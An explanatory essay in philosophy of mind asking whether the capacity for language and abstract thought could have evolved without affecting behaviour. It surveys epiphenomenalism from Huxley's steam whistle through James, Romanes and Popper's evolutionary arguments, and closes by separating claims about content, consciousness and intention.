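# Could the capacity for language and abstract thought have evolved without affecting behaviour?

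## What would it mean for thought to have no effect on behaviour?

Philosophers of mind disagree about whether thoughts have any effects. The everyday view is that they do. Someone who sees a dark sky, thinks it will rain and takes an umbrella would give that thought as her reason. Some scientific explanations take the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the example of economists who explain market swings by traders' beliefs about next month's oil price.

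Suppose the thought played no part in the act. She could still have had it, and could still have left the umbrella behind on a cloudless day. Light from the dark sky triggers an event in her brain that causes both the thought that it will rain and a further brain event, which leads through nerves and muscles to her hand closing on the umbrella. The thought then comes just before the grasp every time but contributes nothing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) compares this to a falling barometer, which precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure produces both.

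Even if thoughts have no effect on behaviour, it is still true that a woman who took her umbrella would not have taken it if she had not thought it would rain, because normally the thought is missing only when the brain event behind it is missing too. So the fact that people who think differently act differently does not settle whether thoughts affect behaviour. The two views differ only about a case nobody can produce, in which every event in her brain stays the same but the thought is gone. If the thought has no effect, she would still take the umbrella.

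### Huxley's steam whistle

Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes mental states but that these states have no physical effects. Doctors in the late nineteenth century used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, the psychologist William James seems to have coined "epiphenomenalism" in 1890, for a theory he rejected. The best-known statement of the view came earlier, in the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley's published lecture *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). Huxley compared the consciousness of animals to a locomotive's steam whistle. The engine produces the whistle's sound, but the sound has no influence on the engine.

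Huxley argued from cases in which elaborate behaviour seems to go on without any consciousness. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain still walks, hops and swims. A French ex-sergeant with a brain injury from the war of 1870 sometimes entered a state in which he showed no sign of pain and drank vinegar as readily as water. In that state he once wrote to his general to recommend himself for a medal. His doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, and the man kept writing on the one beneath. After signing the last sheet, which was otherwise blank, he went through the motions of reading it over and made corrections where the missing words would have been.

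Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the man unconscious. Even if he was, the case shows only that a brain can produce such acts without consciousness, not what consciousness contributes when it is present. Huxley nevertheless thought that the same reasoning held for human beings in their ordinary state. He called the feeling of willing an act a "symbol" of the brain state that causes the act. He also quoted at length from the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet, who in 1755 had sketched a bolder hypothesis that included language and reasoning. Bonnet imagined a body that reasons and carries out plans by itself while the soul looks on. For this body, words are just motions in the organs of hearing and voice, and the order of the motions represents its judgments.

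### Causal closure

Most people find all this absurd, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats epiphenomenalism as a theory of last resort. The main reason philosophers are drawn to it is causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, one that is enough by itself to bring the event about. In the umbrella example, her fingers close because muscles contract. The muscles contract because nerve cells release a chemical onto them, and the cells release it because electrical pulses have reached their ends. Each pulse depends on charged particles passing through tiny gates in the cell's membrane. William Robinson, a philosopher who defends epiphenomenalism and thinks it a perfectly natural view, argues in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally* (2003) that anyone who keeps the details of this chain in mind will find it unbelievable that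 something could cause an action while bypassing them.

Closure does not yield epiphenomenalism without help. The argument, set out in full, runs as follows:

1. The movement of her hand has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Her thought is not identical with that cause or with any part of it.
3. Bodily movements do not routinely have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. Therefore her thought did not cause the movement.

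The case for step 1 is inductive. Scientists have found the causes of a great many physical events and have never needed a purely mental one. That record is strong, although nobody has traced the whole path through a human brain from seeing a dark sky to reaching for an umbrella. Closure is a claim about how the world happens to be, and some philosophers reject it. Lynne Baker argued that if closure conflicts with explanations as well entrenched as the umbrella one, we should reject closure.

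Step 3 allows an event to have two sufficient causes occasionally. For example, two of the men who stabbed Caesar may each have dealt a fatal wound. But it rules out this kind of coincidence happening every time someone moves deliberately. A few philosophers accept that it does happen every time, on the ground that the mental and the physical cause would each have produced the movement without the other.

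Step 2 is the one that most philosophers now deny, since they think that each mental event simply is an event in the brain. If they are right, the thought that it will rain has whatever effects that brain event has, and Huxley's whistle is the wrong comparison. A narrower worry survives, though, and Fred Dretske's example of a soprano brings it out. She sings the word "freedom" on a high note and a window shatters. Her singing broke the glass, but the meaning of the word had nothing to do with it; a nonsense syllable at the same pitch and volume would have done as well. A thought might likewise move a hand without its being *about rain* making any difference. (The exclusion argument, which has a large literature of its own, extends the worry to every mental property that is distinct from the physical ones.)

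### Thoughts and feelings

The content of a thought is what it is about, or what it says. In the example, the content is that it will rain. Contents can be true or false, and one can follow from another. The phenomenal quality of a state is what it feels like to be in it, such as the hurt of a pain. Somebody can believe that some roses are pink without anything pink appearing to her, but pink does appear to somebody who stares at a green patch and then sees a pink afterimage on a white wall. Many states have both content and phenomenal quality. In one of Robinson's examples, a visitor to the zoo sees an elephant. He believes that there is an elephant in front of him, which he could equally have believed from behind a wall, and he also has the visual experience of its grey.

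An argument that sensations have no effects need not apply to beliefs, because Step 2 of the closure argument is easy to doubt in the case of belief. Believing something may be the same thing as having a brain organised in a certain way, much as being a pump is having parts arranged so as to move fluid. An engineer could explain everything a pump does by its valves and pistons, but Robinson thinks it would be absurd to conclude that pumps do not move fluid. It is much harder to suppose that the pink of an afterimage is the same thing as a certain ratio of firing rates among nerve cells. So a person can consistently hold that the feeling of pain has no effects while beliefs have many.

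A thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's raises a difficulty about how the content of a thought could affect behaviour, one that does not arise for the feeling of pain. In it, the clear, tasteless liquid in the lakes of a distant planet is a substance other than H2O. A person there who is otherwise just like someone on Earth, and who thinks "this is water", is thinking about that other substance. Yet she reaches for the glass in exactly the same way as her counterpart on Earth. What she is thinking about depends on her surroundings, while the movement of her arm seems to depend only on what goes on inside her.

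The two questions are connected because people have beliefs about their feelings. If a pain causes someone to believe they are in pain, and that belief causes them to go to the doctor, the pain has had a physical effect. An epiphenomenalist about pain therefore has to say either that pains do not cause such beliefs or that the beliefs have no physical effects either.

For language and abstract thought, content matters most. Abstract thought is thinking about what is not present or not particular, such as numbers, kinds, rules and possibilities. Thinking about rain that has not yet fallen is a simple example. There may be something it feels like to think that seven is a prime number, but the thought is useful in arithmetic because of its content, not the feeling.

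### The capacity, and what counts as behaviour

People inherit the capacity to form and combine thoughts, but not particular thoughts, such as that it will rain this afternoon. Only something heritable can evolve. *Misconception Monday*, a series for teachers from the National Center for Science Education, explains that a bodybuilder's muscles are not an adaptation because the bodybuilder's children do not inherit them. Huxley similarly distinguished an infant's inborn cry from learning to speak, which sets the inborn mechanism "to new tunes".

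Thought affects behaviour if some thoughts sometimes lead people to act differently than they otherwise would have. Many single thoughts have no such effect, as when a man lying awake wonders whether there is a largest prime number and then falls asleep. This is not evidence that thinking in general has no effect on behaviour.

Behaviour includes speech. *Behavioural biologists don't agree on what constitutes behaviour* (Levitis, Lidicker and Freund, 2009) reports a survey in which biologists contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. It proposes defining behaviour as the "internally coordinated responses (actions or inactions) of whole living organisms" to internal or external stimuli, excluding changes better understood as development. Talking fits this definition, and so does staying at home because of the weather. If thinking that it will rain makes a father tell his daughter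 to take a coat, his thought has affected behaviour, even if he does nothing else. An epiphenomenalist about thoughts must therefore deny that thoughts cause even people's reports of them.

Producing sentences is behaviour, so the ability to produce them affects behaviour. The only question about language is whether the thinking and understanding that accompany sentences affect which sentences people produce or what hearers do next.

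### Selection, adaptations and by-products

In the simplest case Lloyd describes in *Adaptation*, natural selection needs a population whose members differ in some trait, an environment that allows those with one version to reproduce more than those with another, and offspring that reliably inherit their parents' version. The more successful version then makes up a growing share of the population. An adaptation is a trait that became common because it had an effect that helped its bearers reproduce. A by-product is a trait that spread because it was tied to another trait that selection favoured.

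The human chin seems to be largely a by-product. No other primate has one, and biologists have proposed various uses for it, such as resisting the strain of chewing. In *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026) measured 532 skulls and their jaws from fifteen species and subspecies of ape, including humans, and estimated what the common ancestors had looked like. They then tested which changes on the human line were too large to be chance and which measurements selection had acted on directly. Of nine measurements around the chin, only three fitted direct selection. Three showed no significant selection, and three had changed in the opposite direction to the pressure on them, evidently because they were tied to other parts of the skull. Selection had favoured smaller front teeth and changes in the skull that went with walking upright. The University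 at Buffalo's announcement of the study, *Keep your chin up* (2026), compares the chin to the space under a staircase, which exists only because of the stairs.

An adaptation, then, must have benefited its bearers, whereas a by-product need not have. Many philosophers have inferred that thought must affect behaviour, since otherwise natural selection could not have favoured it. Whether they are right depends on two questions that are easily confused. If thinking had changed nothing that anyone did or said, could the capacity for language and abstract thought have arisen in some of our ancestors, and could it then have spread to almost every human being?

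## How does the argument from natural selection run?

Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and within about twenty years people were using natural selection to argue that minds must have effects. Scholars disagree about who did so first. Corabi (2014), in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, credits the English philosopher Herbert Spencer together with William James. Besedin (2016), in *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?*, writes more cautiously that Spencer "allegedly" stated the argument in the 1870 edition of his *Principles of Psychology*. That would be four years before Huxley's lecture, but the view it opposed was older than the lecture. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, quotes the philosopher Shadworth Hodgson, who wrote in 1865 that the brain, rather than earlier states of consciousness,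 produces our states of consciousness.

A bigger difficulty is that Klein counts Spencer among the epiphenomenalists whom James was attacking. James took from Spencer the explanation that harmful things mostly feel bad because selection would have killed off any breed that enjoyed them. This works only if enjoying something leads an animal to seek it out, so an epiphenomenalist cannot use it. It seems to have been James who turned Spencer's explanation into an objection to epiphenomenalism.

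### James and Romanes

In *Are We Automata?* (1879), James set out to refute a theory he had once worked out himself but never published. He thought both sides had so far offered preferences rather than evidence. Some people like to keep physical and mental explanations apart, while others want everything in the world to act on everything else. He also could not appeal to the feeling that our thoughts move us, because his opponents called that feeling an illusion. So he looked for what he called circumstantial evidence.

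He argued that consciousness has evolved slowly through the animal series, and that in this it resembles "all organs that have a use". If epiphenomenalism were true, consciousness would have no use, so finding a use for it would refute the theory. Klein calls this the domain-general objection because it applies to conscious states of every kind, including both thoughts and pains.

James then tried to say what consciousness is useful for. A beheaded frog twitches its leg every time acid touches its skin. An animal with large cerebral hemispheres can respond to a far greater range of circumstances, but James thought this made its responses less reliable. He compared such a brain's responses to throws of dice and proposed that consciousness loads the dice. On his account, when several courses of action come to mind, attention strengthens the one that suits the animal's interests, and the nerve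 process behind it prevails.

James took reasoning to be another case of the same thing. A drinker struggling with temptation can think of the glass in front of him as only lager, as medicine, or as a treat for the Fourth of July. If he instead thinks of it as a case of drunkenness, and keeps thinking of it that way, he leaves it alone. Classifying the glass one way rather than another is abstract thought, and on James's account it determines what the man does.

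Much of James's argument is dated. He supposed that a large brain by itself would act more or less at random. But one nerve process can strengthen another without outside help, and an epiphenomenalist will say that this is all that happens when the man leaves the glass alone. James also expected children to inherit their parents' habits, which biologists no longer accept. The general objection does not rest on either assumption, and it is the part that others repeated. Lev Lopatin, for instance, put a version of it to Russian readers in 1889.

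Besedin thinks that George Romanes, a biologist who had worked with Darwin, may have arrived at the argument independently in 1882. Romanes gave it again in a Cambridge lecture of 1885, which opens his *Mind and Motion and Monism* (1895). He said it would be "wholly anomalous" for the faculties of mind to have developed further and further throughout the animal kingdom while being no use to animals, and he added that this holds whatever one thinks of natural selection. He relied on the observation that, on any large scale, the organs and functions of animals are useful to them, and he asked why the highest functions should be the exception. The human chin is a weak counterexample because it is only a small bump of bone, whereas thinking occupies a large organ that uses a lot of energy.

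Romanes drew a different conclusion from the argument than James did. He held that a change in the mind and the corresponding change in the brain are one event known in two ways, as someone may both see a violin string vibrate and hear the note. He did not believe that the mind acts on the brain. On his view, thinking is useful because the brain event is useful. The argument, if it works, therefore counts against epiphenomenalism without favouring any one of its rivals.

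### Popper's Darwinian point of view

The best-known modern version is by Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. Popper divided what exists into World 1, of physical things; World 2, of mental experiences; and World 3, of the mind's products, such as tools, languages and theories. Huxley was the first of all Darwinians, in Popper's words, and yet Popper thought that his epiphenomenalism clashed with Darwinism. He summed up the Darwinian point of view in four principles:

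1. Natural selection is the only theory known at present that can explain how purposeful processes, and higher forms of life in particular, came about.
2. Natural selection concerns physical survival, that is, how common competing genes become, and so it essentially explains physical effects.
3. If it is to account for mental experience, it must explain how the evolution of experience systematically gives organisms instruments for survival.
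4. Every explanation by natural selection is incomplete, because it has to assume many competing mutations and selection pressures, some of them unknown.

An epiphenomenalist can accept much of this. In Popper's example, a man reads a book, and the epiphenomenalist says that the book changes the structure of his brain, which alters how he is disposed to act, and that such dispositions matter greatly for survival. The epiphenomenalist adds that the man's learning something and forming new opinions makes no difference. Popper thought it a decisive objection that this account admits World 2 (mental states) but denies it any biological function, and so cannot explain in Darwinian terms how World 2 evolved.

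Popper's argument has a gap. His third principle is conditional, and an epiphenomenalist can answer that selection explains the brain while experience merely came along with it. Only his first principle counts against this answer, and that principle is a claim about which theories people knew of in 1977. Klein finds a similar gap in James's argument about pleasure and pain, which relies on the unstated premise that if selection cannot explain a pattern in our feelings, nothing in evolution can.

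In *Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind* (1978), Popper put the point more briefly, writing, "If Huxley had been right, mind would be useless." He added that a useless mind could not have evolved by natural selection. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, reconstructs this as a deduction whose crucial premise is that useless features do not evolve. The philosophers C. D. Broad and Frank Jackson pointed out that useless features do evolve when they come along with useful ones. Popper's own wording was a little more careful, since he spoke only of evolution by natural selection.

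He wrote that the evolution of language seems explicable only if even a primitive language helps in the struggle for life. Once some language exists, people's linguistic abilities compete, selection favours the better ones for their biological effects, and language reaches a higher level. Since speaking is itself behaviour, an epiphenomenalist can agree that a shouted warning saves lives. The argument counts against epiphenomenalism only if selection also favoured the thinking that goes with the words because of that thinking's own effects.

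### The argument in numbered steps

Applied to language and abstract thought, the selection argument runs as follows:

1. People inherit the capacity for language and abstract thought, and this capacity evolved.
2. It evolved because natural selection favoured it.
3. Natural selection favours a capacity only for its effects on survival and reproduction.
4. A mental capacity has effects on survival and reproduction only through behaviour.
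5. The capacity for thought affects behaviour only through the thoughts that people have when they use it.
6. Therefore thought affects behaviour.

Premise 5 is easy to leave out, because "the capacity for thought affects behaviour" and "thought affects behaviour" sound like the same claim. With it, the argument is valid. If thought had no effect on behaviour, then by premise 5 the capacity for thought had none either. By premise 4 the capacity did not help anyone survive or reproduce, so by premise 3 selection did not favour it, which contradicts premise 2. Premise 1 makes premise 2 credible, since selection cannot favour what nobody inherits, but the derivation does not use it.

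Strictly, the conclusion is only that the capacity for language and abstract thought affected behaviour in the past. Goosebumps raised the fur of our hairier ancestors and now do very little, so a capacity that once affected behaviour may no longer do so. This limitation is minor, because nobody seriously suggests that thinking has lost its effect on behaviour.

Worry may be an exception to premise 4, but this exception doesn't help the epiphenomenalist. Worry can keep a man's heart racing all night, which may shorten his life whatever he does the next day. But if worry causes this, a mental state has a physical effect, and epiphenomenalism is false.

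Premise 3 is true if "favours" is used strictly, so that selection favours a property because of what that property does. In a looser sense, selection "favours" whatever becomes common as a result of it, including features that merely came along with useful ones, and premise 3 is false. Both premises have to use the word in the same sense, so premise 2 must mean that the capacity spread because of something it did, not just that it spread while selection was at work.

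That is a substantial claim, and the obvious one to dispute. Klein shows that James knew not every mental trait is an adaptation. James attributed the morbid fear of heights to an incidental peculiarity of the nervous system, because it varies enormously between people and plainly does more harm than good. He expected a trait shaped by selection to be nearly universal and to look well suited to some use. Biologists still reason this way. For example, birds have a structure in the eye called the pecten, which is rich in blood vessels and sticks out in front of the retina. Biologists took it for an adaptation before they had a good account of its function, simply because it was so complex.

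Language and abstract thought do well on these tests. Almost everyone learns to speak, and the ability to build new sentences from old words is complex. Premise 2 is therefore likely, though still open to doubt. But the complexity that biologists can examine is in brains and speech, and epiphenomenalists don't deny that these are useful.

This is why premise 5 is the other weak point. A child inherits a way of building a brain that can produce thoughts. An epiphenomenalist can say that this brain produces thoughts as well as speech and movement, and that selection favoured it only for the speech and movement. Premises 1 to 4 would then be true and the conclusion false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the epiphenomenalist's reply: if the neural causes of behaviour are sufficient for it, and selection favoured them, there is no further effect for selection to account for.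 Someone who thinks that a thought simply *is* a brain event will readily accept premise 5.

### Proof or best explanation?

The phrase "circumstantial evidence" does not claim proof, but Besedin attributes a strong version of the argument to James. It observes that conscious states go together with behaviour, concludes that consciousness is important in human evolution, and infers that consciousness has effects and that epiphenomenalism is false. Besedin judges this unsound because the importance of consciousness for natural selection would have to be an empirical finding, and epiphenomenalists can show that no observation establishes it. Settling the matter would require observing the same brain without the thought, which nobody can do. "Unsound" may be too harsh, since a premise that nobody can demonstrate may still be true, but an argument with such a premise will not force an epiphenomenalist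 to change her mind.

A claim about probability is easier to defend. Mørch reads James this way, as inferring the best explanation: epiphenomenalism is compatible with the facts but makes them less probable than its rivals do. Let H be the hypothesis that thought affects behaviour, and let E be the fact that nearly all human beings have the capacity for it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

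P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The odds on H given E are the odds before considering E, multiplied by how many times more probable E is if H is true than if it is false. For example, suppose someone puts the odds at four to one against H because of causal closure. If E is twenty times as probable if H is true, she should now put them at five to one in favour. If E is only twice as probable, the odds are still two to one against.

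The result then depends on how probable E would be if thoughts had no effects. An epiphenomenalist will say that E would be just as probable, because the brain processes would have had the same effects and selection would still have favoured them. In that case E does not change the odds. So moving from proof to probability makes doubts about premise 2 less serious, but it does not remove the difficulty with premise 5.

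Corabi objects, as Mørch explains it, that the bare claim that pain has effects gives no reason to expect that it makes animals avoid things rather than do something else. The same goes for thoughts. If someone's abstract thoughts regularly led him to act in useless ways, they would still be affecting his behaviour. To predict E, one has to add that thoughts tend to help, and this more specific hypothesis is less probable to begin with. Corabi concludes that the argument fails. Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, defends James's formulation against Corabi and calls it "formidable", although he is an epiphenomenalist.

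Besedin's moderate version of the argument compares whole theories. Epiphenomenalists keep causal closure by giving up the idea that consciousness matters in evolution, which leaves their theory of mind cut off from a central part of biology. Any theory that kept both causal closure and an evolutionary role for consciousness would be preferable.

Besedin's candidate is the "local interactionism" of the Russian philosopher Vadim Vasilyev. In *The Hard Problem Of Consciousness and Two Arguments For Interactionism*, Vasilyev starts from the idea that a brain could have reached exactly its present state by a different route. A person with a different past would have different memories, and therefore different beliefs and desires. Since people's behaviour correlates with their desires, she would behave differently even though her brain state was the same. Her desires would therefore affect her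 behaviour in a way that her brain state alone did not.

This is hard to believe. Most philosophers would say that she would have the same memories as before and that many of them would now be false. Vasilyev relies on the premise that people's memories are generally correct, but that premise is about ordinary lives and is poor evidence about such an unusual case. It is also doubtful that he preserves causal closure in the sense that motivated epiphenomenalists. He takes it to mean that every physical event has an immediate physical cause, but the usual principle requires a *sufficient* physical cause. If two people in identical brain states and identical surroundings can act differently, neither brain state was sufficient by itself.

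The moderate version does not depend on Vasilyev, however. The identity theory, on which thoughts are brain events, allows thinking to be useful while preserving causal closure. This gives anyone who finds the theory credible a good reason to prefer it to epiphenomenalism. Vasilyev rejects it, and so do epiphenomenalists, most of whom adopted their position because they had already concluded that some mental states cannot be physical. The theory's better fit with biology will do little to persuade epiphenomenalists.

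### Popper's charge of self-defeat

Popper separately objected that epiphenomenalism makes reasons irrelevant. James had already noted that, on the automaton theory, we are wrong to suppose that premises lead us to conclusions; the thoughts occur in that order only because the nerve processes behind them do. Popper applied this to epiphenomenalists themselves, who argue for a view on which arguments cannot influence what anyone says, writes or does, since physical and chemical processes account for all of it. He called the position suicidal, but wrote that his objection "does not refute epiphenomenalism". He concluded that if epiphenomenalism is true, nobody can take what people say in its support seriously as a reason.

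Popper's complaint does not depend on evolution. If humans had come into existence last week, with brains and languages but no ancestors, there would be no history of selection to explain, but the complaint would be just as good or bad as it is now. Likewise, an epiphenomenalist who showed that thought spread as a by-product would not have shown that she holds her view for a reason.

Many philosophers raise a related objection about knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism. If a woman's pain does not cause her to say "I am in terrible pain", it seems that she would say so whether or not she was in pain. Her words would then be no evidence of her pain, even to herself.

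Robinson replies by considering the everyday story, in which pain causes one brain event, which causes another, which causes the words. Examining the later brain event would not show whether the pain helped to cause it or the pain's own cause produced it directly. Yet everyone who accepts the everyday story thinks that this event conveys knowledge of the pain. Robinson suggests that it does so because it would not be happening unless the pain had recently occurred. This is also true on the epiphenomenalist's story, in which the pain and the words have a common cause. David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, instead holds that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, so knowing about them does not require being affected by them.

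Chalmers's reply is about experiences, and it is not obvious how it would help with reasons. Robinson's reply applies to reasons more easily. An epiphenomenalist who says that causal closure convinced her would not have said so unless she had thought about closure. The brain processes behind that thought led to the ones behind her conviction. Being physical also does not make a process unreliable. A pocket calculator gives the right sum even though its circuits respond to voltages, not numbers.

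But a calculator gives correct answers because somebody designed its circuits to follow arithmetic. Nobody designed the brain, so an epiphenomenalist needs to explain why its processes would follow logic if the content of a thought never influences what comes next. The natural explanation for her to try is that selection favoured brains that reasoned well.

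## Which claims about the effects of thought does the argument reach?

The selection argument concludes that thought affects behaviour, and plenty of people who say that thought does nothing would agree with that. A neuroscientist may mean only that the brain starts preparing a movement before anyone feels an urge to make it. A philosopher may mean that thoughts move the hand through their electrical and chemical properties, so that what they are about plays no part. Neither of them is saying what Huxley said. At least five claims go by the same slogan:

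- A: No mental state has any physical effect.
- B: Thoughts have physical effects, but never because of their content.
- C: Thoughts have physical effects, but never because they are conscious.
- D: The intention that someone feels just before acting does not cause the act, though earlier deliberation may.
- E: Thoughts guide action less often, or less directly, than people suppose.

A is epiphenomenalism and B is content epiphenomenalism. In *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, Mathieson (2024) gives that name to a view whose core is C, because its supporters argue for it from psychological experiments. Only A contradicts the conclusion of the selection argument. According to B and C, thoughts have effects. D allows that last week's decision may have caused today's act, and E presupposes that thoughts sometimes guide action.

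### How the claims are related

A leaves open whether thoughts affect one another. Robinson (2019), in *Notes to Epiphenomenalism*, distinguishes the view that mental events have no effects at all from the view that they may cause other mental events but never anything physical. On the second view, thinking of the premises might cause someone to think of the conclusion. Robinson ignores the difference because it would hardly change the arguments. He is right as far as selection goes, because a train of thought with no physical effects cannot help anyone survive, however coherent it is.

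If no mental state has any physical effect, then no thought has one because of its content or because it is conscious, and no intention causes the movement that follows it. Thoughts would also guide action less often than people suppose, since they would never guide it and people suppose that they sometimes do. A therefore entails the denial that each of the other claims makes, but not the concession in B and C that thoughts have effects. None of these denials entails A, so refuting A does not refute them, just as the baby may be asleep even if not everyone in the house is.

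B and C are about properties of thoughts. A cause can have properties that contribute nothing to its effect. When Dretske's soprano broke the window by singing "freedom", for example, the word's meaning contributed nothing. According to B, the fact that a thought is about rain likewise contributes nothing to what the thought causes.

C could be true even if B is false. Elzein (2020), in *Free Will & Empirical Arguments for Epiphenomenalism*, points out that unconscious states can have content, and describes a driver who signals a turn without being aware of it but could easily explain why if asked. He signals left rather than right because he intends to turn left, so the content of his intention matters even though he is not conscious of it. If being conscious of an intention never added anything, C would be true.

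B could also be true while C is false. Suppose the driver brakes late because he is absorbed in a conscious thought about his brother, but would have braked just as late if he had been thinking about his dinner. If all the effects of thoughts were like this one, thoughts would affect behaviour because they were conscious but never because of what they were about.

D is independent of both B and C. A woman lies awake deciding whether to resign, and in the morning she tells her manager that she is leaving. Even if the intention she felt just before speaking came too late to cause her words, her deliberation during the night may have caused them, and done so because of its content and because it was conscious. In that case D is true of her, while B and C are false. If instead that intention set off the words purely through its electrical effects on other nerve cells, D is false, while B and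 C may be true.

E is the weakest claim. It is true if people are wrong often enough about how they made their choices, as when a man believes he chose a coat by weighing its merits but really took the one nearest the door. D implies E, given that people usually think the intention they feel just before acting causes the action. But E can be true even if all the other claims are false, and how surprising it is depends on what people already believed.

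### Three readings of one thesis

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that the feeling of consciously willing an act misleads people about what causes it. In *When consciousness matters*, Nahmias (2002) identifies three theses that Wegner might have in mind.

Wegner's claim that conscious will is an illusion could mean that dualism is false, so no non-physical mind moves the body. The illusion would then be like the old belief that the sun goes round the earth, which rests on how things look from where people stand. Nahmias thinks it would be odd for Wegner to have meant this, since most psychologists and philosophers already reject dualism. Thought could also still affect behaviour, because a decision that is a brain event can move an arm as other brain events do. This is how Romanes could reject both dualism and Huxley's view.

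Another possibility is that epiphenomenalism is true. Wegner cites Huxley's steam whistle and writes as if the mind were a driver who cannot see into the engine room. But he also writes that the feeling of will helps people appreciate and remember what they have done. Remembering changes what people later say and do, so a feeling that helps them remember has physical effects, and A is false. Nahmias therefore doubts that Wegner means to endorse epiphenomenalism.

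Nahmias thinks modular epiphenomenalism is the reading that fits the book best. On this view, one system in the brain produces the act, and a separate system interprets what the person is doing in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and produces the experience of willing. The second system receives information about the act but sends nothing back early enough to influence it. This is a claim about wiring and timing, and it could be true even if every mental state were a physical state. It implies D, at least for the acts it covers.

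Nahmias replies that people's plans lie outside this account. Someone who decides to drive home or water the plants forms a general plan without specifying most of the movements. A batter has no time to form an intention about his swing once the ball is in the air, but he had already decided to try to hit it. Nahmias also quotes a footballer on her stoppage-time equaliser in the 2000 Olympic final: "I had no thoughts. My body just did what it did." She had trained for years so that she could act without thinking. Nahmias thinks it would be a miracle if the brain's system for deliberating and planning had no influence on its system for moving the body.

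Wegner held that the experience of will does not cause the act, so he asked why people would have it, and "What good is an epiphenomenon?" His answer was that it tells people which acts are their own and so guides their sense of responsibility. If he is right, selection could have favoured the feeling for what it does after the act. Wegner may be wrong about this use, but because it is possible, we cannot infer that the feeling of will causes the acts it accompanies just because the feeling evolved.

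### A conscious intention, or the consciousness of it

When someone says that a conscious intention caused an act, the sentence has two meanings. Mathieson, in *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*, separates them as follows:

1. I have a conscious intention to do something, and the intention causes me to do it.
2. I have a conscious intention to do something, and my being conscious of the intention causes me to do it.

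Thoughts can affect behaviour even if being conscious of them makes no difference, because people's intentions can cause behaviour without their being aware of them. Mathieson complains that writers on both sides promise to discuss consciousness and then discuss intentions, thoughts and emotions instead. In one experiment, people who had imagined themselves using cable television were more likely than others to have subscribed several months later. This is evidence that imagining affects behaviour. But the experimenters did not compare conscious with unconscious imagining, so it is not yet evidence that being conscious of the imagining made any difference.

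The same ambiguity affects D. A person may have an intention for some time before noticing it. Evidence that people become aware of an intention too late for the awareness to cause the act therefore does not show that the intention itself came too late to cause it.

It also makes some views hard to place. The psychologists David Oakley and Peter Halligan hold that an unconscious system in the brain does all the reasoning, planning and deciding. According to Mathieson, they think this system selects some of its products, including thoughts and intentions, for a running story about oneself, which awareness merely observes. If the unconscious reasoning counts as thinking, their view is close to C, because thinking does nearly everything and only awareness has no effect. If only the thoughts in the story count, their view is much closer to A.

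This choice also matters for the selection argument, which assumes that the capacity for thought affects behaviour only through the thoughts people have when they use it. If unconscious thoughts count, this assumption is easier to believe, but the conclusion that thought affects behaviour is compatible with Oakley and Halligan's account of the brain. If only conscious thoughts count, the conclusion conflicts with their account, but they will reject the assumption.

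### What each claim would take

The argument's existing premises are enough to refute A, if they are true. A is the claim that no mental state has physical effects, so a single thought with a physical effect is enough to make it false. The premises may still be false, because selection may not have favoured the capacity for thought, or the capacity may not have worked through the thoughts themselves. The argument also concerns only abstract thought. It doesn't show that pains or colour experiences have effects, so someone could accept it and remain an epiphenomenalist about those. Corabi thinks people have been wrong to treat the evolutionary argument as a general argument against epiphenomenalism, and on this point at least he seems to be right.

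To count against B, the argument must add that selection favoured thoughts for their content, not just that it favoured brain states that have content. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga draws this distinction in *Against "Sensible" Naturalism* (2007). He supposes that a certain property of a nerve structure both makes the structure a belief with a certain content and leads to useful behaviour. Selection then favours the property because of the behaviour, not because of the content.

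Plantinga also offers a rough test, on which a cause has an effect in virtue of a property if it would not have had that effect without the property. The meaning of the soprano's word fails this test. The content of a woman's thought that it will rain seems to pass, because she would have left her umbrella behind if the thought had not been about rain. But a falling barometer passes the same test for causing storms, so passing is not enough. A fair test of content would keep all the physical properties of her brain the same and change only what the thought is about. Plantinga thinks a belief altered in this way would have the same effect on behaviour (quoted in Law 2012).

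Plantinga and the defenders of the selection argument agree that selection cannot favour content if content has no effect on behaviour. The defenders add that selection did favour content, and conclude that B is false. Plantinga adds that B is probably true if naturalism is, and concludes that selection would then not favour true beliefs over false ones. Their shared premise does not settle who is right. Asserting that selection favoured content would beg the question against a content epiphenomenalist, so that claim needs independent support, perhaps from the way the contents of people's thoughts fit what they do.

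Against C, the argument needs the premise that the capacity for thought requires awareness, in the sense that being conscious is part of what made thinking useful. It is not enough that awareness always accompanies abstract thought, because it might do so and contribute nothing, like Huxley's whistle.

"Conscious" can also mean more than one thing. Mathieson adapts an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which a man absorbed in his writing suddenly realises that a leaf blower has been droning outside for some time. There was plausibly something it was like to hear the drone all along, so he was phenomenally conscious of it. But until he noticed it, he could not have mentioned it or taken it into account. He lacked access consciousness of the drone, which is the availability of a mental state for reasoning and for controlling speech and action.

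For language, the premise about access consciousness is nearly true by definition, because a speaker can tell somebody what she thinks only if the thought is available for speech. If selection favoured people who could tell others their thoughts, it favoured this availability. That doesn't show that selection favoured the feeling of having a thought. Elzein notes that access to a mental state does not obviously require any particular character of experience. Mathieson suspects that philosophers separate access consciousness from felt experience too sharply, since the way a pain feels may be part of what makes people avoid its cause. If he is right, we would learn that from studying consciousness, not from the fact that the capacity for thought evolved.

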